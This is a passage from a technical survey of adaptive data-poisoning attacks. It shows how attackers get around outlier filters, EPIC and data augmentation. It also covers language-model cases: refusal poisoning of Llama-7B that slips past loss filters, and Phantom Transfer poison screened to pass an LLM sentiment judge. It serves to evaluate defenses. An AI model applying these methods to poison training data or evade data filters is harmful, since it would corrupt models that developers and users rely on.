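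Defense-GAN cleans images with many steps of gradient descent. Its designers differentiated through this loop and fooled their strongest model less than 5% of the time, even with no limit on the size of the change to the image. Athalye and colleagues instead treated the loop as a single identity step and succeeded 45% of the time with small changes. The identity is a reasonable stand-in for an image cleaner because the cleaner returns an image similar to its input. Training takes in a dataset and returns model parameters, so a poisoning attacker can use the identity only for individual operations inside the training run, not for the whole run.

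Averaging over randomness also takes more compute when the defense acts during training, because each sample of the random choices requires a complete training run. The victim will use different random seeds from the attacker's, which changes the initial parameters, the order of the batches, the crops and any added noise. *TARO* (2026) evaluates a test-time defense with 50 attack steps and 15 draws per step, or 750 runs of the defense for each attack. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes the compute needed for such attacks as growing rapidly, even though each run there only cleans an audio clip. If each of the 750 runs in *TARO* were a training run, the attacker would need to train 750 models to create one set of poisons.

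One simulated run already averages over many crops, because a victim who augments images draws new crops in every epoch. But it covers only one initialization and one batch order. *MetaPoison*'s staggered models add variety with less computation than additional full runs would need.

A poisoning attacker may also get only one attempt. A test-time attacker can often resubmit the same image until the defense happens to draw a transformation that lets the attack succeed. To rule out such luck, Athalye and colleagues also reported results that counted an attack on a randomized defense as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten. A poisoned dataset may be used in only one training run, with seeds the attacker never sees, so an evaluator has to measure success by training new victim models from scratch with seeds that were not used to create the poison.

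## Filters that remove suspicious training points

A filter consists of a score $s_\beta(x,y)$, statistics $\beta$ fitted to the training data, and a threshold $\tau$. The points that pass make up the *feasible set* $\mathcal F_\beta$. The keep-or-drop decision lacks a usable derivative, so an attacker can substitute one or use a method that doesn't need one.

### One poisoned point and a fixed threshold

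Suppose a victim wants the mean of 99 clean numbers, which average 0 and all lie between −3 and 3. An attacker adds one number $x$ to push the mean as high as possible. Before averaging, the victim discards every number with an absolute value above 3. If $m$ is 1 when $x$ stays and 0 when it goes, the victim's estimate is

$$\frac{m\,x}{99+m}.$$

The best poison is $x=3$, which shifts the mean by 0.030.

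An attacker who treats $m$ as the constant 1 gets a slope of 1/100 everywhere and keeps raising $x$. The real filter then discards $x$, so the mean doesn't shift. Recomputing $m$ at every step doesn't help, because the slope is still 1/100 until $x$ crosses 3 and zero after that.

The attacker can instead replace $m$ with the sigmoid weight $w$ from the previous section, using $|x|$ as the score and 3 as the threshold. Raising $x$ now makes the poison larger but reduces its weight, and the two effects balance where $x(1-w)\approx\kappa$. At temperature $\kappa=0.1$, this happens near $x=2.68$. The real filter keeps that point, and the mean shifts by 0.027, about a tenth less than the best poison achieves. The table shows the result at other temperatures and the slope an attacker would get when starting outside the range, at $x=4$.

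| Temperature | Where $x$ settles | Shift under the real filter | Slope at $x=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.54 | 0 | −0.0009 |
| 1 | 2.56 | 0.0256 | −0.0052 |
| 0.1 | 2.68 | 0.0268 | −0.00002 |
| 0.01 | 2.94 | 0.0294 | about $-10^{-43}$ |

Above a temperature of about 1.5, the optimum of the relaxed problem lies outside the range the real filter accepts, and the attack fails completely. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 brings $x$ close to the cutoff but leaves an attacker who starts at $x = 4$ with no usable slope. Starting at temperature 1 and lowering it gradually avoids both problems in this example. Using the real mask in the forward pass and the sigmoid only in the backward pass, as in BPDA, doesn't bring $x$ all the way to the cutoff. At temperature 0.1, this method also settles near $x = 2.68$, because the sigmoid already slopes downward before the cutoff.

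Projection is simpler. The attacker follows the slope of 1/100, and whenever $x$ ends up above 3, sets it back to 3. This gives the full shift of 0.030 from any starting point and needs no derivative of the mask. It does require a way to find the nearest point that passes, which can be hard if the score comes from a neural network. The attacker can then subtract a penalty and maximize

$$\frac{x}{100}-\lambda\max(0,|x|-3).$$

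For any $\lambda$ above 0.01, the maximum is at 3. The slope outside the range is $0.01-\lambda$, which is negative, so gradient ascent moves back into the range. The penalty is computed from the score, which changes smoothly, rather than from the keep-or-drop decision.

### Five filters treated as constraints

In 2018 Koh and colleagues applied projection to real datasets. Their victims trained two-class linear models, mainly support vector machines (SVMs), which minimize the hinge loss. The attacker could add poisoned points equal to 3% of the clean data, and the victim discarded the 5% of points in each class with the highest scores. They tested five filters, one at a time:

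| Filter | Fitted statistics | Score of a point |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | Mean $\mu_y$ of each class | Distance to its class mean, $\lVert x-\mu_y\rVert$ |
| Slab | Mean of each class | Distance from its class mean along the line joining the means, $\lvert(\mu_+-\mu_-)^\top(x-\mu_y)\rvert$ |
| Loss | A model trained on all the data, unfiltered | Its loss under that model |
| SVD | The main directions $V$ in which the data varies | Length of the part outside those directions, $\lVert(I-VV^\top)x\rVert$ |
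| k-NN | The entire dataset | Distance to its fifth-nearest neighbor |

They wrote the L2 and slab filters as constraints on the poison:

$$\max_{D_p\subseteq\mathcal F_\beta} L(\hat\theta;D_{\text{test}}),\qquad \hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta L(\theta;D_c\cup D_p).$$

The filter no longer appears in the victim's training problem. Every poisoned point passes by construction, and Koh and colleagues assume that the filter removes no clean points either, so the victim trains on everything. The inverse-Hessian formula then supplies the poison gradient. With step size $\alpha$, each update is

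$$x\leftarrow\Pi_{\mathcal F_\beta}\big(x+\alpha\,\nabla_x L(\hat\theta;D_{\text{test}})\big),$$

where $\Pi$ returns the nearest point in the feasible set. For the L2 filter alone, $\Pi$ pulls an outlying point straight back toward its class mean until the distance equals the threshold. The slab filter restricts the point to the space between two parallel planes. The two regions together are convex, so there is only one nearest point, and a standard solver finds it.

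The other three filters are awkward to use as constraints. The region the k-NN filter accepts depends on the poisoned points, and the loss filter's region depends on the trained model, which the attack is trying to change. If the attacker requires the poisoned points to have low loss under the current model at every step, the points can barely change the model. Koh and colleagues instead placed the poisoned points close together. This gets the points past the k-NN filter, pulls the SVD directions toward them, and makes the model more likely to fit them, which lowers their loss.

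Concentrating the poison need not weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that if the feasible set is fixed and convex for each class, two distinct points, one per class, can produce any SVM or logistic regression model that a more varied set of the same size could produce. For an SVM, each poisoned point that affects the model contributes $-yx$ to the training gradient, so replacing several such points in one class with the same number of copies of their average leaves the total unchanged, and the average is also feasible because the set is convex. In practice, merging the points changes $\beta$ and therefore the feasible set, but this tends to make concentrated points look more normal. An attacker can get around a filter that deletes exact duplicates by adding a little random noise to each copy.

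Concentrating the poisoned points also reduces computation. The Enron spam dataset has 4,137 training emails, so a 3% budget allows 124 poisoned points. The attacker needs two gradients and two projections per step instead of 124 of each.

When computing the poison gradient, the improved attack also replaces the hinge loss with a smooth curve, as Koh and Liang had done for influence calculations:

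$$\ell_{\text{smooth}}=\delta\log\!\big(1+e^{(1-y\theta^\top x)/\delta}\big).$$

This approaches the hinge as $\delta$ goes to 0. Unlike the sigmoid mask, it repairs a derivative inside the victim's training and leaves the filter exact.

### Whole-number inputs

The Enron features are word counts, which must be non-negative whole numbers. Koh and colleagues let the counts take any non-negative value during optimization and then rounded each one up or down at random. A count of 2.3 becomes 3 with probability 0.3 and 2 otherwise, so the average stays at 2.3.

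Rounding preserves the average but increases the expected squared length. If a poison has 1,000 coordinates equal to 0.1 and the class mean is zero, its squared length is 10 and its distance to the mean is about 3.2. After rounding, about 100 coordinates equal 1 and the rest equal 0, so the distance is about 10. Rounding can therefore move a poison from well inside the L2 filter's limit to far outside it. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) allowed for this increase by using a tighter limit during optimization, which also excluded useful poisons.

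Koh and colleagues constrained the expected squared distance after rounding instead. For a rounded coordinate $\hat x$,

$$\mathbb E[\hat x^2]=\max_{k\ge 0}\big((2k+1)x-k(k+1)\big).$$

This function equals $x^2$ at whole numbers and joins those values with straight lines. Because it is a maximum of linear functions, the attacker can express the limit as a set of linear inequalities. The resulting linear-programming relaxation also tends to give solutions that are already nearly whole numbers, so rounding changes them less. Koh and colleagues repeated each rounded point two or three times, because rounding each copy independently would scatter the copies and make them easier for the k-NN filter to detect.

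### What better optimization was worth

On Enron, the basic gradient attack raised test error from 3% to at most 10%. It already used projection, but it optimized every poisoned point separately, used the exact hinge loss and rounded without the linear-programming relaxation. The improved attack reached 21% according to the paper's text and 23% according to a figure caption. Both attacks had the same knowledge and the same 3% budget, so the basic attack understated the possible damage by half or more. Koh and colleagues isolated only the effect of the relaxation, which added a few percentage points to test error. They tested the smoothed hinge loss and the concentrated points only together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from a better gradient and how much from better evasion.

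The improved gradient attack wasn't the strongest one available either. In a comparison where every attack used filter statistics from the clean data, it reached 18.3%. An attack that avoids the poison gradient reached 22.5%. It begins with *decoy parameters* $\theta_d$, a model that has high test error but still fits the clean training data fairly well. Koh and colleagues produced candidates by training on the clean data plus copies of test points with flipped labels. The attacker then looks for two poisoned points that would make the victim's training stop at $\theta_d$:

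$$\min_{x_+,x_-\in\mathcal F_\beta}\big\|\,g_c+\epsilon_+\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta_d;x_+,1)+\epsilon_-\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta_d;x_-,-1)\big\|^2.$$

Here $g_c$ is the gradient of the regularized clean loss, and $\epsilon_+$ and $\epsilon_-$ are the amounts of poison in each class. If the total is zero, $\theta_d$ minimizes the victim's loss. Like gradient matching, this method works at a fixed set of parameters and doesn't simulate a training run. For an SVM with fixed amounts of poison, the problem is convex. Solving it took 27 seconds on two processor cores to reach 17% error, while the gradient attack took 286 minutes with a graphics card.

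Decoy parameters also make the loss filter easier to evade, because the attacker can require each poisoned point to have a low loss under $\theta_d$. Koh and colleagues added this constraint to an attack from the 2017 paper, which repeatedly adds the feasible point with the highest loss under the current model and then updates the model. The unconstrained attack caused 10.0% error against the loss filter, while the constrained attack caused 23.7% error against the most effective of the five filters.

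The loss filter was more effective when the attacker made wrong assumptions about the victim's training. If the victim made a single pass of stochastic gradient descent instead of solving the problem exactly, or used the logistic loss instead of the hinge, the attacks still worked well against the other four filters but were much less effective against the loss filter. Whenever a filter's score comes from the trained model, errors in the attacker's inner loop also cause errors in predicting which points will pass.

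### When the poison moves the filter

If we fix $\beta$ and assume that the filter removes no clean points, we ignore the damage that poisoned points can do by shifting the filter's statistics or causing it to discard useful clean points.

Both effects appear if the earlier example has 70 clean numbers and 30 poisoned copies of $x$, and the victim keeps every number within 3 of the mean of all 100. An attacker who treats that mean as fixed at its clean value of 0 chooses $x=3$ and shifts the victim's estimate by 0.90. But the poison moves the mean to $0.3x$, so it passes the filter as long as $0.7x\le 3$. The attacker can therefore raise $x$ to 4.29 and shift the estimate by 1.29, which is 43% more. The victim now keeps only numbers from −1.71 to 4.29, so the filter also removes any clean number below −1.71, which raises the estimate further. With 3 poisoned numbers in 100, accounting for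 the moving mean increases the shift by only 3%.

Koh and colleagues account for the shift in statistics by alternately optimizing the poison with $\beta$ fixed and refitting $\beta$ to the poisoned data. In the example with 30 copies, this moves $x$ from 3 to 3.9, then to 4.17, and on toward 4.29. The method can work poorly when the feasible set changes a lot between rounds, because the old poison may no longer pass the filter. On Enron with 3% poison, refitting raised test error by a few percentage points.

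The difference was much larger on MNIST-1-7, a dataset of handwritten ones and sevens, when the attacker added poison equal to 30% of the clean data. The gradient attack raised test error by 1.1 percentage points with frozen statistics and by 7.5 points with refitted statistics. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang had already raised error from 1% to 40% in 2017 with a method built for this pair of filters.

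That method is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization over matrices. Steinhardt and colleagues showed that the worst poison for a given model needs at most four distinct points. The loss and the filter constraints depend only on a 7-by-7 matrix of inner products among those four points, the two class means and the model's parameter vector. The program finds the best locations for a given division of the poison among the four points, and an outer loop tries random divisions. The resulting attack put almost all its poison in one place. This moved the class mean and rotated the slab, so the poison could sit far beyond the other class's mean and still pass the filter. When the filter used the true class means, which the attacker cannot move, none of the attacks they tried raised the error above 4%.

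An evaluator who ran only the frozen gradient attack at this budget would have concluded that the filter worked almost perfectly. Koh and colleagues acknowledged that the gap between 7.5 and 39 points could come from poor step sizes, poor starting points, or a weakness of alternating optimization with this much poison, but they didn't determine which. The thresholds may also have differed, since Steinhardt and colleagues illustrated their filter with a cutoff that removes 30% of the clean data, compared with 5% in the later paper. But a stricter cutoff would normally make the attack harder, so this difference is unlikely to explain why the earlier attack did so much better.

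The measured error in these experiments includes the effect of any clean points that the real filter removed, but nobody searched for poison that would make the filter remove the most valuable ones. Koh and colleagues note that this omission favors the defender.

For smooth statistics, an attacker can also differentiate through the fitting step instead of alternating. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{ds_\beta(x)}{dx}=\frac{\partial s_\beta}{\partial x}+\frac{\partial s_\beta}{\partial\beta}\,\frac{\partial\beta}{\partial x}.$$

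An attacker who freezes $\beta$ drops the second term. In the example with 30 copies, the first term is 1 and the second is −0.3 when all the copies move together, so the score rises by only 0.7 per unit of $x$.

The same rule covers other kinds of preprocessing. *Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time* (Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues, 2019) computes the poison gradient for linear regression as the derivative of the trained model with respect to the transformed data, multiplied by the derivative of the transformed data with respect to the original data. An attacker can work out each factor separately and combine them freely. The paper's main example is a victim who forecasts a time series from the series' past values. Each value can be an input in some training examples and the target in another, so changing it alters several examples, and the matrix product accounts for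 all of these changes at once.

They tested this on synthetic series of 100 values, with the attacker trying to move the forecasting model toward a chosen target. Their loss is half the squared distance to that target and starts at 0.84 for the nearest group of targets. A perturbation of length at most 0.25 reduced it to 0.39 on average, and one of length at most 2.0 reduced it to 0.29. The framework requires a differentiable transformation, such as centering the data or adding polynomial terms, so a hard filter would still need one of the substitutes above.

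Freezing $\beta$ is correct when the attacker cannot influence it. In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019), the victim fits L2 and slab filters to an initial clean dataset that the attacker cannot alter. The feasible set is therefore fixed, and the attacker can project onto it without approximating the filter.

### Filters that run during training

Some victims filter the training data repeatedly while the model learns. The best-known example for image classifiers is EPIC, introduced in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022). It relies on the observation that an attack needs only a few of its poisoned images to succeed. In a sample of 500 images poisoned by gradient matching for a model trained from scratch, only 8% were necessary. During training, the gradients of these effective poisons move away from those of their own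 class. These gradients also differ from one another, because each poison begins as a different image.

After a warm-up period, EPIC repeats these steps every few epochs:

1. Compute a cheap stand-in for each example's gradient, namely the gradient of its loss with respect to the input of the network's last layer.
2. Within each class, choose a set of *medoids*, examples whose gradients together best represent the class. Their number is typically 10% to 30% of the data.
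3. Assign every example to the medoid with the closest gradient.
4. Permanently drop each medoid that has no example assigned to it other than itself.

None of these selection steps has a useful derivative, because the choice of medoids, the assignments and the test for isolation all stay constant under small changes to an image and then change abruptly. The score also depends on the current model, so an attacker who unrolls training would have to approximate these steps many times, and each decision would affect later ones. Gradient matching has no step that could represent EPIC's filtering.

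EPIC worked very well against existing poisons. Yang and colleagues tested it on 100 poisoned datasets published by the inventors of gradient matching. The attack's success rate fell from 45% to 1%, and test accuracy fell from 95% to 90%. Against Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack that also matches gradients, success fell from 78.5% to 11.6% over 20 datasets. But none of these poisons had been optimized against EPIC. Yang and colleagues say their attacker knows the defense strategy, but they discuss adaptive attacks without running any.

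According to Yang and colleagues, an adaptive attacker would need to create clusters of effective poisons, either by giving them similar gradients throughout training or by choosing suitable starting images. They expect the first approach to be prohibitively compute-intensive and possibly less effective, and they report that starting from similar images doesn't produce clusters. They leave optimizing the choice of images to future work.

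The isolation test suggests that even small clusters of poisons could survive. If two poisoned images have nearly the same gradient and one is chosen as a medoid, the other is unlikely to be chosen too. It joins the first one's cluster instead, which protects the first from removal. An attacker could add a term to the gradient-matching objective that pulls each poison's gradient toward that of one partner, evaluated on models from several stages of training. This would resemble the concentrated points that defeated the k-NN filter in 2018. The published results for EPIC don't show whether such pairs would stay together throughout training.

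Later comparisons continued to use standard attacks. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) called EPIC the state of the art in detecting poisoned images with correct labels, and tested it against gradient matching and two older attacks. In *Like Oil and Water* (2025), gradient matching still succeeded 13.3% of the time under EPIC. That paper also found that EPIC removed clean examples from under-represented groups at about the same rate as poisoned ones. An attacker might be able to exploit this, since the removed clean examples could be the ones that keep the model accurate on a chosen target.

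Average success rates may also hide large differences between targets. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) ran 72,000 gradient-matching attacks on undefended CIFAR-10 models, using the 50 easiest and 50 hardest targets in each class. For airplanes, the attack succeeded 93.8% of the time on easy targets and 47.3% on hard ones. EPIC's 1% is an average over 100 preset benchmark targets, so it doesn't show how well EPIC protects the targets that are easiest to attack.

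### Learned filters and recent tests

A filter can also use a trained model to judge text or images. An attacker with a copy of that model can usually differentiate its score, so adding a penalty on the score gives a usable gradient. Recent tests of such filters have more often used unadapted poison, rewording or simple screening than this gradient.

Loss-based filters are still unreliable for language models. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-7B on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned to make the model refuse certain requests. Dropping the half of the data with the highest loss removed only 48% of the poison, about as much as random deletion would. The paper attributes this to the model's earlier safety training, which had already taught it to refuse, so the poisoned answers didn't have unusually high loss. In the terms of the 2018 experiments, this poison was in the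 feasible set from the start.

General anomaly detectors did little better in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026). The paper mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary ones from a mathematics dataset, then tested three text anomaly detectors and a language model that judged each example's quality. The most promising detector missed most of the poisoned examples. Its F1 score was 0.378, where 1 means flagging every poisoned example and nothing else.

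An attacker who can generate many candidates can get past a filter without a gradient by discarding the candidates it would flag. For their Phantom Transfer attack, Draganov and colleagues had a language model write short answers while secretly favoring a target such as the United Kingdom. They discarded every answer that matched one of about 100 text patterns related to the target. Another model, GPT-5.1-mini, then rated each remaining answer three times for favorable sentiment, and they kept only those that scored zero every time. Like projection, this ensures that every remaining point passes the check, but it works even when the filter returns just a score. It is practical only if enough candidates pass and those that pass still carry the harmful effect. Subliminal learning seems to let the effect persist in this case.

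*TraceGuard* (2026) presents a filter for paired images and text and tests it against adaptive versions of three existing attacks. These versions spread the poison over two, four or eight alternative wordings of the target text, and some also reoptimize the images. The filter still caught all the poison from two of the attacks, BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav. Only the third, TGB, exposed a weakness, as two alternative wordings were enough to reduce the share of poison caught from 100% to 12.67%. Against an undefended model, the adapted TGB poison succeeded 33.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for the original.

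## Random and discrete data augmentation

Augmentation changes the training images themselves, rather than selecting among them as a filter does. Victims usually augment to improve accuracy, but it also means the model rarely sees a poisoned image exactly as the attacker made it. For a fixed random draw, most augmentations have a simple exact derivative, so the attacker only has to average over draws with EOT. JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction involve no randomness, but they contain a rounding step that needs a substitute derivative.

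### Derivatives for a fixed draw

Let $u$ be the augmented image that the model receives, and let $v$ be the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to $u$. The chain rule converts $v$ into a gradient for the poisoned image $x_i$:

| Augmentation | Augmented image $u$ | Gradient for $x_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Flip or crop | $P_r x_i$ | $P_r^\top v$ |
| Mixup | $\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j$ | $\lambda v$ |
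| CutMix | $M\odot x_i+(1-M)\odot x_j$ | $M\odot v$ |
| Cutout | $M\odot x_i$ | $M\odot v$ |

The matrix $P_r$ moves pixels to new positions, and its transpose moves each gradient value back to the pixel it came from. Mixup blends the poisoned image $x_i$ with a second training image $x_j$. CutMix pastes a box from $x_j$ over part of $x_i$, and cutout fills a box in $x_i$ with black. The mask $M$ is 0 inside the box and 1 outside, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Mixup and CutMix also blend the two labels, so an attacker who simulates them has to choose partner images and use their labels in the loss.

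Mixup weakens the poison by shrinking the perturbation: an equal mixture of two images reduces it from 16/255 to 8/255, and an equal mixture of four reduces it to 4/255. CutMix with equal shares leaves the perturbation at full strength in half the pixels and removes it from the rest. Averaged over many boxes, this also halves each pixel's perturbation. But the squared length of the whole perturbation falls to a quarter under two-image mixup and only to a half under CutMix. CutMix therefore preserves more of the perturbation in any one draw, although the attacker doesn't know which part.

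MaxUp makes $m$ augmented versions of each image and trains only on the one with the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{x}\Big[\max_{j\le m}L(u_j,\theta)\Big].$$

If version $j^*$ has the highest loss, the derivative of the maximum is the derivative of $L(u_{j^*},\theta)$. Suppose four cutouts of a poisoned image have losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The victim trains on the fourth, but an attacker who averages over random cutouts gives it a weight of only a quarter. The attacker can instead copy the victim's rule and differentiate through the chosen version. When a different version becomes the one with the highest loss, the maximum changes continuously, but its gradient, which the victim uses to update the model, jumps. As with a hard filter, the attacker's derivative leaves out the effect of this jump.

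### Two ways to adapt

An attacker who uses gradient matching can account for augmentation in two places. One is the surrogate. The attacker trains it with the victim's augmentation, obtains parameters $\theta_{\text{aug}}$, and then optimizes the poisons without augmenting them, using the training gradient

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta_{\text{aug}}),y_i\big).$$

The other is the poison itself. At every step the attacker draws a new augmentation $r$, applies it to the poisoned image and differentiates through it:

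$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(F(a(x_i+\Delta_i;r),\theta_{\text{aug}}),y_i\big).$$

Training the surrogate with augmentation brings its parameters closer to the victim's. But unless the attacker also augments the poisons while optimizing them, the attack optimizes unaugmented images, which the victim will hardly ever train on. Researchers may call the attack adaptive in either case, so readers have to check whether the poisons were augmented too.

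In 2020, Geiping and colleagues augmented the poisons at each of 250 optimization steps. They drew a random shift, a crop and sometimes a flip for every poisoned image, resampled the result to the original size with bilinear interpolation, and differentiated through the resampling. With this interpolation, a shift of 0.3 pixels makes each new pixel 70% of one old pixel and 30% of its neighbor, and the gradient flows back in the same proportions. Their victims padded each image with four pixels on every side before cropping, which allows 81 crop positions, or 162 versions with flips. One draw per image per step was enough to produce the rise from 32.5% to 91.25% described earlier.

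Their ablation also includes an attack that didn't augment the poisons but matched gradients on eight surrogates instead of one. It succeeded 78.75% of the time, with a standard error of about 12 points. The table lists this attack's victims as training without augmentation, but the caption says that differentiable augmentation can replace the eight-model ensemble, which makes sense only if the victims did augment. If they did, one surrogate with differentiable augmentation did at least as well as eight without it.

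Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, tested attackers and victims with and without data augmentation, in all four combinations. Their target was a car photographed from all sides instead of a single image. They gave the attacker ten photographs of the car and measured success on the remaining photographs. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over ten seeds, with eight victim models per seed. The table compares the usual gradient-matching objective, which uses only the angle between gradients, with a new one that multiplies the angle term by the squared distance between them.

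| Attacker augments | Victim augments | Success, angle only | Success, angle and distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 82.4% | 90.1% |
| No | Yes | 38.8% | 62.9% |
| Yes | No | 12.1% | 33.6% |
| No | No | 39.3% | 79.4% |

The drop in success from 82.4% to 38.8% against augmenting victims is similar to the one in the earlier ablation. The low success against victims who don't augment is more surprising. The attacker may have used part of a limited pixel budget to make the poison robust to shifts that these victims never applied. An attacker who doesn't know whether the victim augments would do better not to augment, since the worst-case success rate with the combined objective is then 62.9% instead of 33.6%.

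The attacker's objective also accounts for much of the apparent protection from augmentation. When the victim trained with augmentation, an attacker who ignored it could raise the success rate from 38.8% to 62.9% by changing only the objective.

### Mixup, cutout, CutMix and MaxUp against gradient matching

Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues tested stronger augmentations in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020). They trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, let the attacker change 1% of the training images by up to 16/255, and created the poisons with gradient matching. They report averaging over 20 runs, each with a random target image, a random wrong label and a newly trained victim.

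Their adaptive attack used only the surrogate, a clean model they trained with the victim's augmentation so that the poisons would come from a model already insensitive to it. They don't describe applying mixup, CutMix or the other new augmentations to the poisons during optimization, although they did use a straight-through estimate when adapting to DP-SGD.

| Victim's augmentation | Success, not adapted | Success, adapted | Accuracy on clean images |
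|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
| Mixup | 45% | 72% | 91.50% |
| Four-way mixup | 5% | 55% | 87.45% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81.25% | 91.64% |
| MaxUp with four cutouts | 5% | 20% | 86.05% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.62% |

Four-way mixup shows most clearly how misleading an unadapted attack can be. The defense looked almost perfect when the attack's success rate was 5%, but a better surrogate alone raised that rate to 55%. The adapted attack had its lowest success rate against MaxUp. However, MaxUp lowered accuracy by six points and four-way mixup lowered it by almost five, so the title's claim of no accuracy tradeoff fits the weaker augmentations better.

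Most of the other differences are small compared with the uncertainty. A success rate from 20 independent runs has a standard error of up to 11 points. On that basis, the rise for four-way mixup is about four standard errors, while the changes for mixup, cutout and MaxUp are each between one and two. Success rates from 20 runs can only be multiples of 5%, so the 72% and 81.25% must come from a different number of runs or a different kind of average, but the paper doesn't specify which.

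The MaxUp result is also an incomplete test of the strongest attack. The surrogate was trained with MaxUp, but the poisons were not optimized on the highest-loss cutout, the version the victim trains on. An attacker could draw four cutouts per poison at each step, keep the one with the highest loss and differentiate through it. That attack might do much better than 20%, or its failure might confirm that MaxUp is a strong defense.

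### Why adaptation lowered success against CutMix

Adapting the attack to CutMix lowered its success rate from 75% to 60%. Borgnia and colleagues attribute this to the attacker not knowing in advance where CutMix will place its box, whereas mixup leaves the whole perturbation in the blended image.

Their backdoor experiment gives this explanation some support. They used a 4-by-4-pixel patch as the trigger. When every image in the attacked class carried it, the backdoor always worked under standard training and under mixup. CutMix reduced its success rate to 36% and raised accuracy on clean images from 85% to 94%. These figures are averages of only four runs, but a bad gradient can't explain them, because the attacker pasted a fixed patch and optimized nothing. CutMix can cover or cut up a small patch, but this result doesn't establish whether it would do the same to a trigger repeated across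 the image.

Unpredictability explains the gradient-matching result less well. Cutout also hides a box that the attacker can't predict, yet adaptation raised success against it from 60% to 81.25%. Random crops are unpredictable too, and Geiping and colleagues overcame them by optimizing over many draws. The victim draws a new box each time it uses an image, so the attacker needs a perturbation that works for most boxes and doesn't have to guess any one of them.

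The 60% success rate is also a poor estimate of what an attacker who knows about CutMix can achieve, because such an attacker could still use the unadapted poisons, which succeeded 75% of the time. Apart from sampling error, the best adaptive attack can't do worse than that. The 60% is therefore either too low because the adaptive attack tested was weak, or a result of chance. If the runs were independent, the 15-point drop is about one standard error, so chance alone could account for it. For the same reason, the comparison between 60% for CutMix and 72% for mixup is weak evidence that CutMix is the better defense against an informed attacker.

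A more complete attack would simulate CutMix on the poisons:

1. For each poisoned image, draw a clean partner and a random box.
2. Paste the box and mix the labels as the victim would.
3. Compute the gradient-matching loss on the mixed images with a surrogate trained under CutMix.
4. Differentiate through the paste, average over several draws if there is enough compute, and update the poison.

In any one draw, the pixels under the box receive no gradient. If each pixel were covered half the time, it would still receive a gradient in about 125 of 250 steps, and an optimizer with momentum would average the gradients over recent boxes. Borgnia and colleagues did not run this attack, but if it also failed, the case for real unpredictability would be much stronger.

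### Unlearnable examples under random transformations

Research on *unlearnable examples* also includes work on differentiating through augmentation. A data owner poisons images before publishing them so that any model trained on them without permission has low accuracy on clean test images. In the terms used so far, the data owner is the attacker and the unauthorized trainer is the victim.

In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) introduced *error-minimizing noise*, which lowers the training loss on each image so that the model has little left to learn from it. They reported that the noise resists data augmentation better than adversarial training, in which the victim trains on images altered to raise the loss.

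Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, tried to make the noise survive both. For a surrogate with parameters $\theta$, they looked for a perturbation $\delta^u$ that solves

$$\min_{\|\delta^u\|\le\rho_u}\ \mathbb E_{t}\Big[\max_{\|\delta^a\|\le\rho_a}\ell\big(F(t(x+\delta^u)+\delta^a,\theta),y\big)\Big].$$

The transformation $t$ is a random augmentation, and $\delta^a$ is the change that the victim makes to the image during adversarial training. At each step, Fu and colleagues drew several transformations and, for each transformed image, found a $\delta^a$ that raised the loss. They then averaged the resulting gradients and updated the poison $\delta^u$. They also updated the surrogate on transformed images, so the method adapts both the surrogate and the poison.

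A repeat of the experiment left out the random transformations. The table gives CIFAR-10 test accuracy for noise of up to 8/255, designed to withstand adversarial training with perturbations of up to 2/255. Every victim model also used standard augmentation.

| Victim's adversarial training | Clean data | Noise with transformations | Noise without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.66% | 20.60% | 29.15% |
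| Up to 2/255 | 92.37% | 25.41% | 91.69% |
| Up to 4/255 | 89.51% | 75.14% | 89.17% |

The noise worked well against a normally trained victim whether or not it was generated with the transformations, so ordinary augmentation alone did not defeat it. But when the victim used adversarial training at 2/255, noise generated without the transformations was almost harmless.

Averaging did not always help. For noise made to withstand changes of 4/255, a victim without adversarial training reached 27.09% accuracy with averaging and 18.55% without it. As Chen and colleagues also found, preparing for a harder victim can weaken the attack against an easier one. *Stable Unlearnable Example* (2023) kept the random transformations in a later version of the method.

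### Rounding in JPEG and bit-depth reduction

JPEG expresses each small block of an image as a sum of wave patterns. It divides the strength $c$ of each pattern by a step size $s$, rounds the result to a whole number, and multiplies by $s$ again when a program opens the file:

$$\hat c=s\cdot\mathrm{round}(c/s).$$

Lower quality settings use larger rounding steps. *FaceGuard* (2021) identifies this rounding as the part of the pipeline that prevents backpropagation, since most of the other operations are differentiable.

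With a strength of 34 and a step size of 20, the ratio is 1.7, which rounds to 2, so the decoded strength is 40. If the poison adds 5, the ratio becomes 1.95 and the decoded strength stays 40. If it subtracts 5, the ratio becomes 1.45 and the decoded strength falls to 20. JPEG therefore erases the first perturbation and quadruples the second, but the derivative at 34 is zero, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

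The straight-through estimator uses a slope of 1 for every pattern, because the division by $s$ and the multiplication by $s$ cancel. An alternative uses a smooth curve. *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024) describes the third-order polynomial that Shin and Song introduced for this purpose in 2017. With $z=c/s$, it replaces $\mathrm{round}(z)$ with

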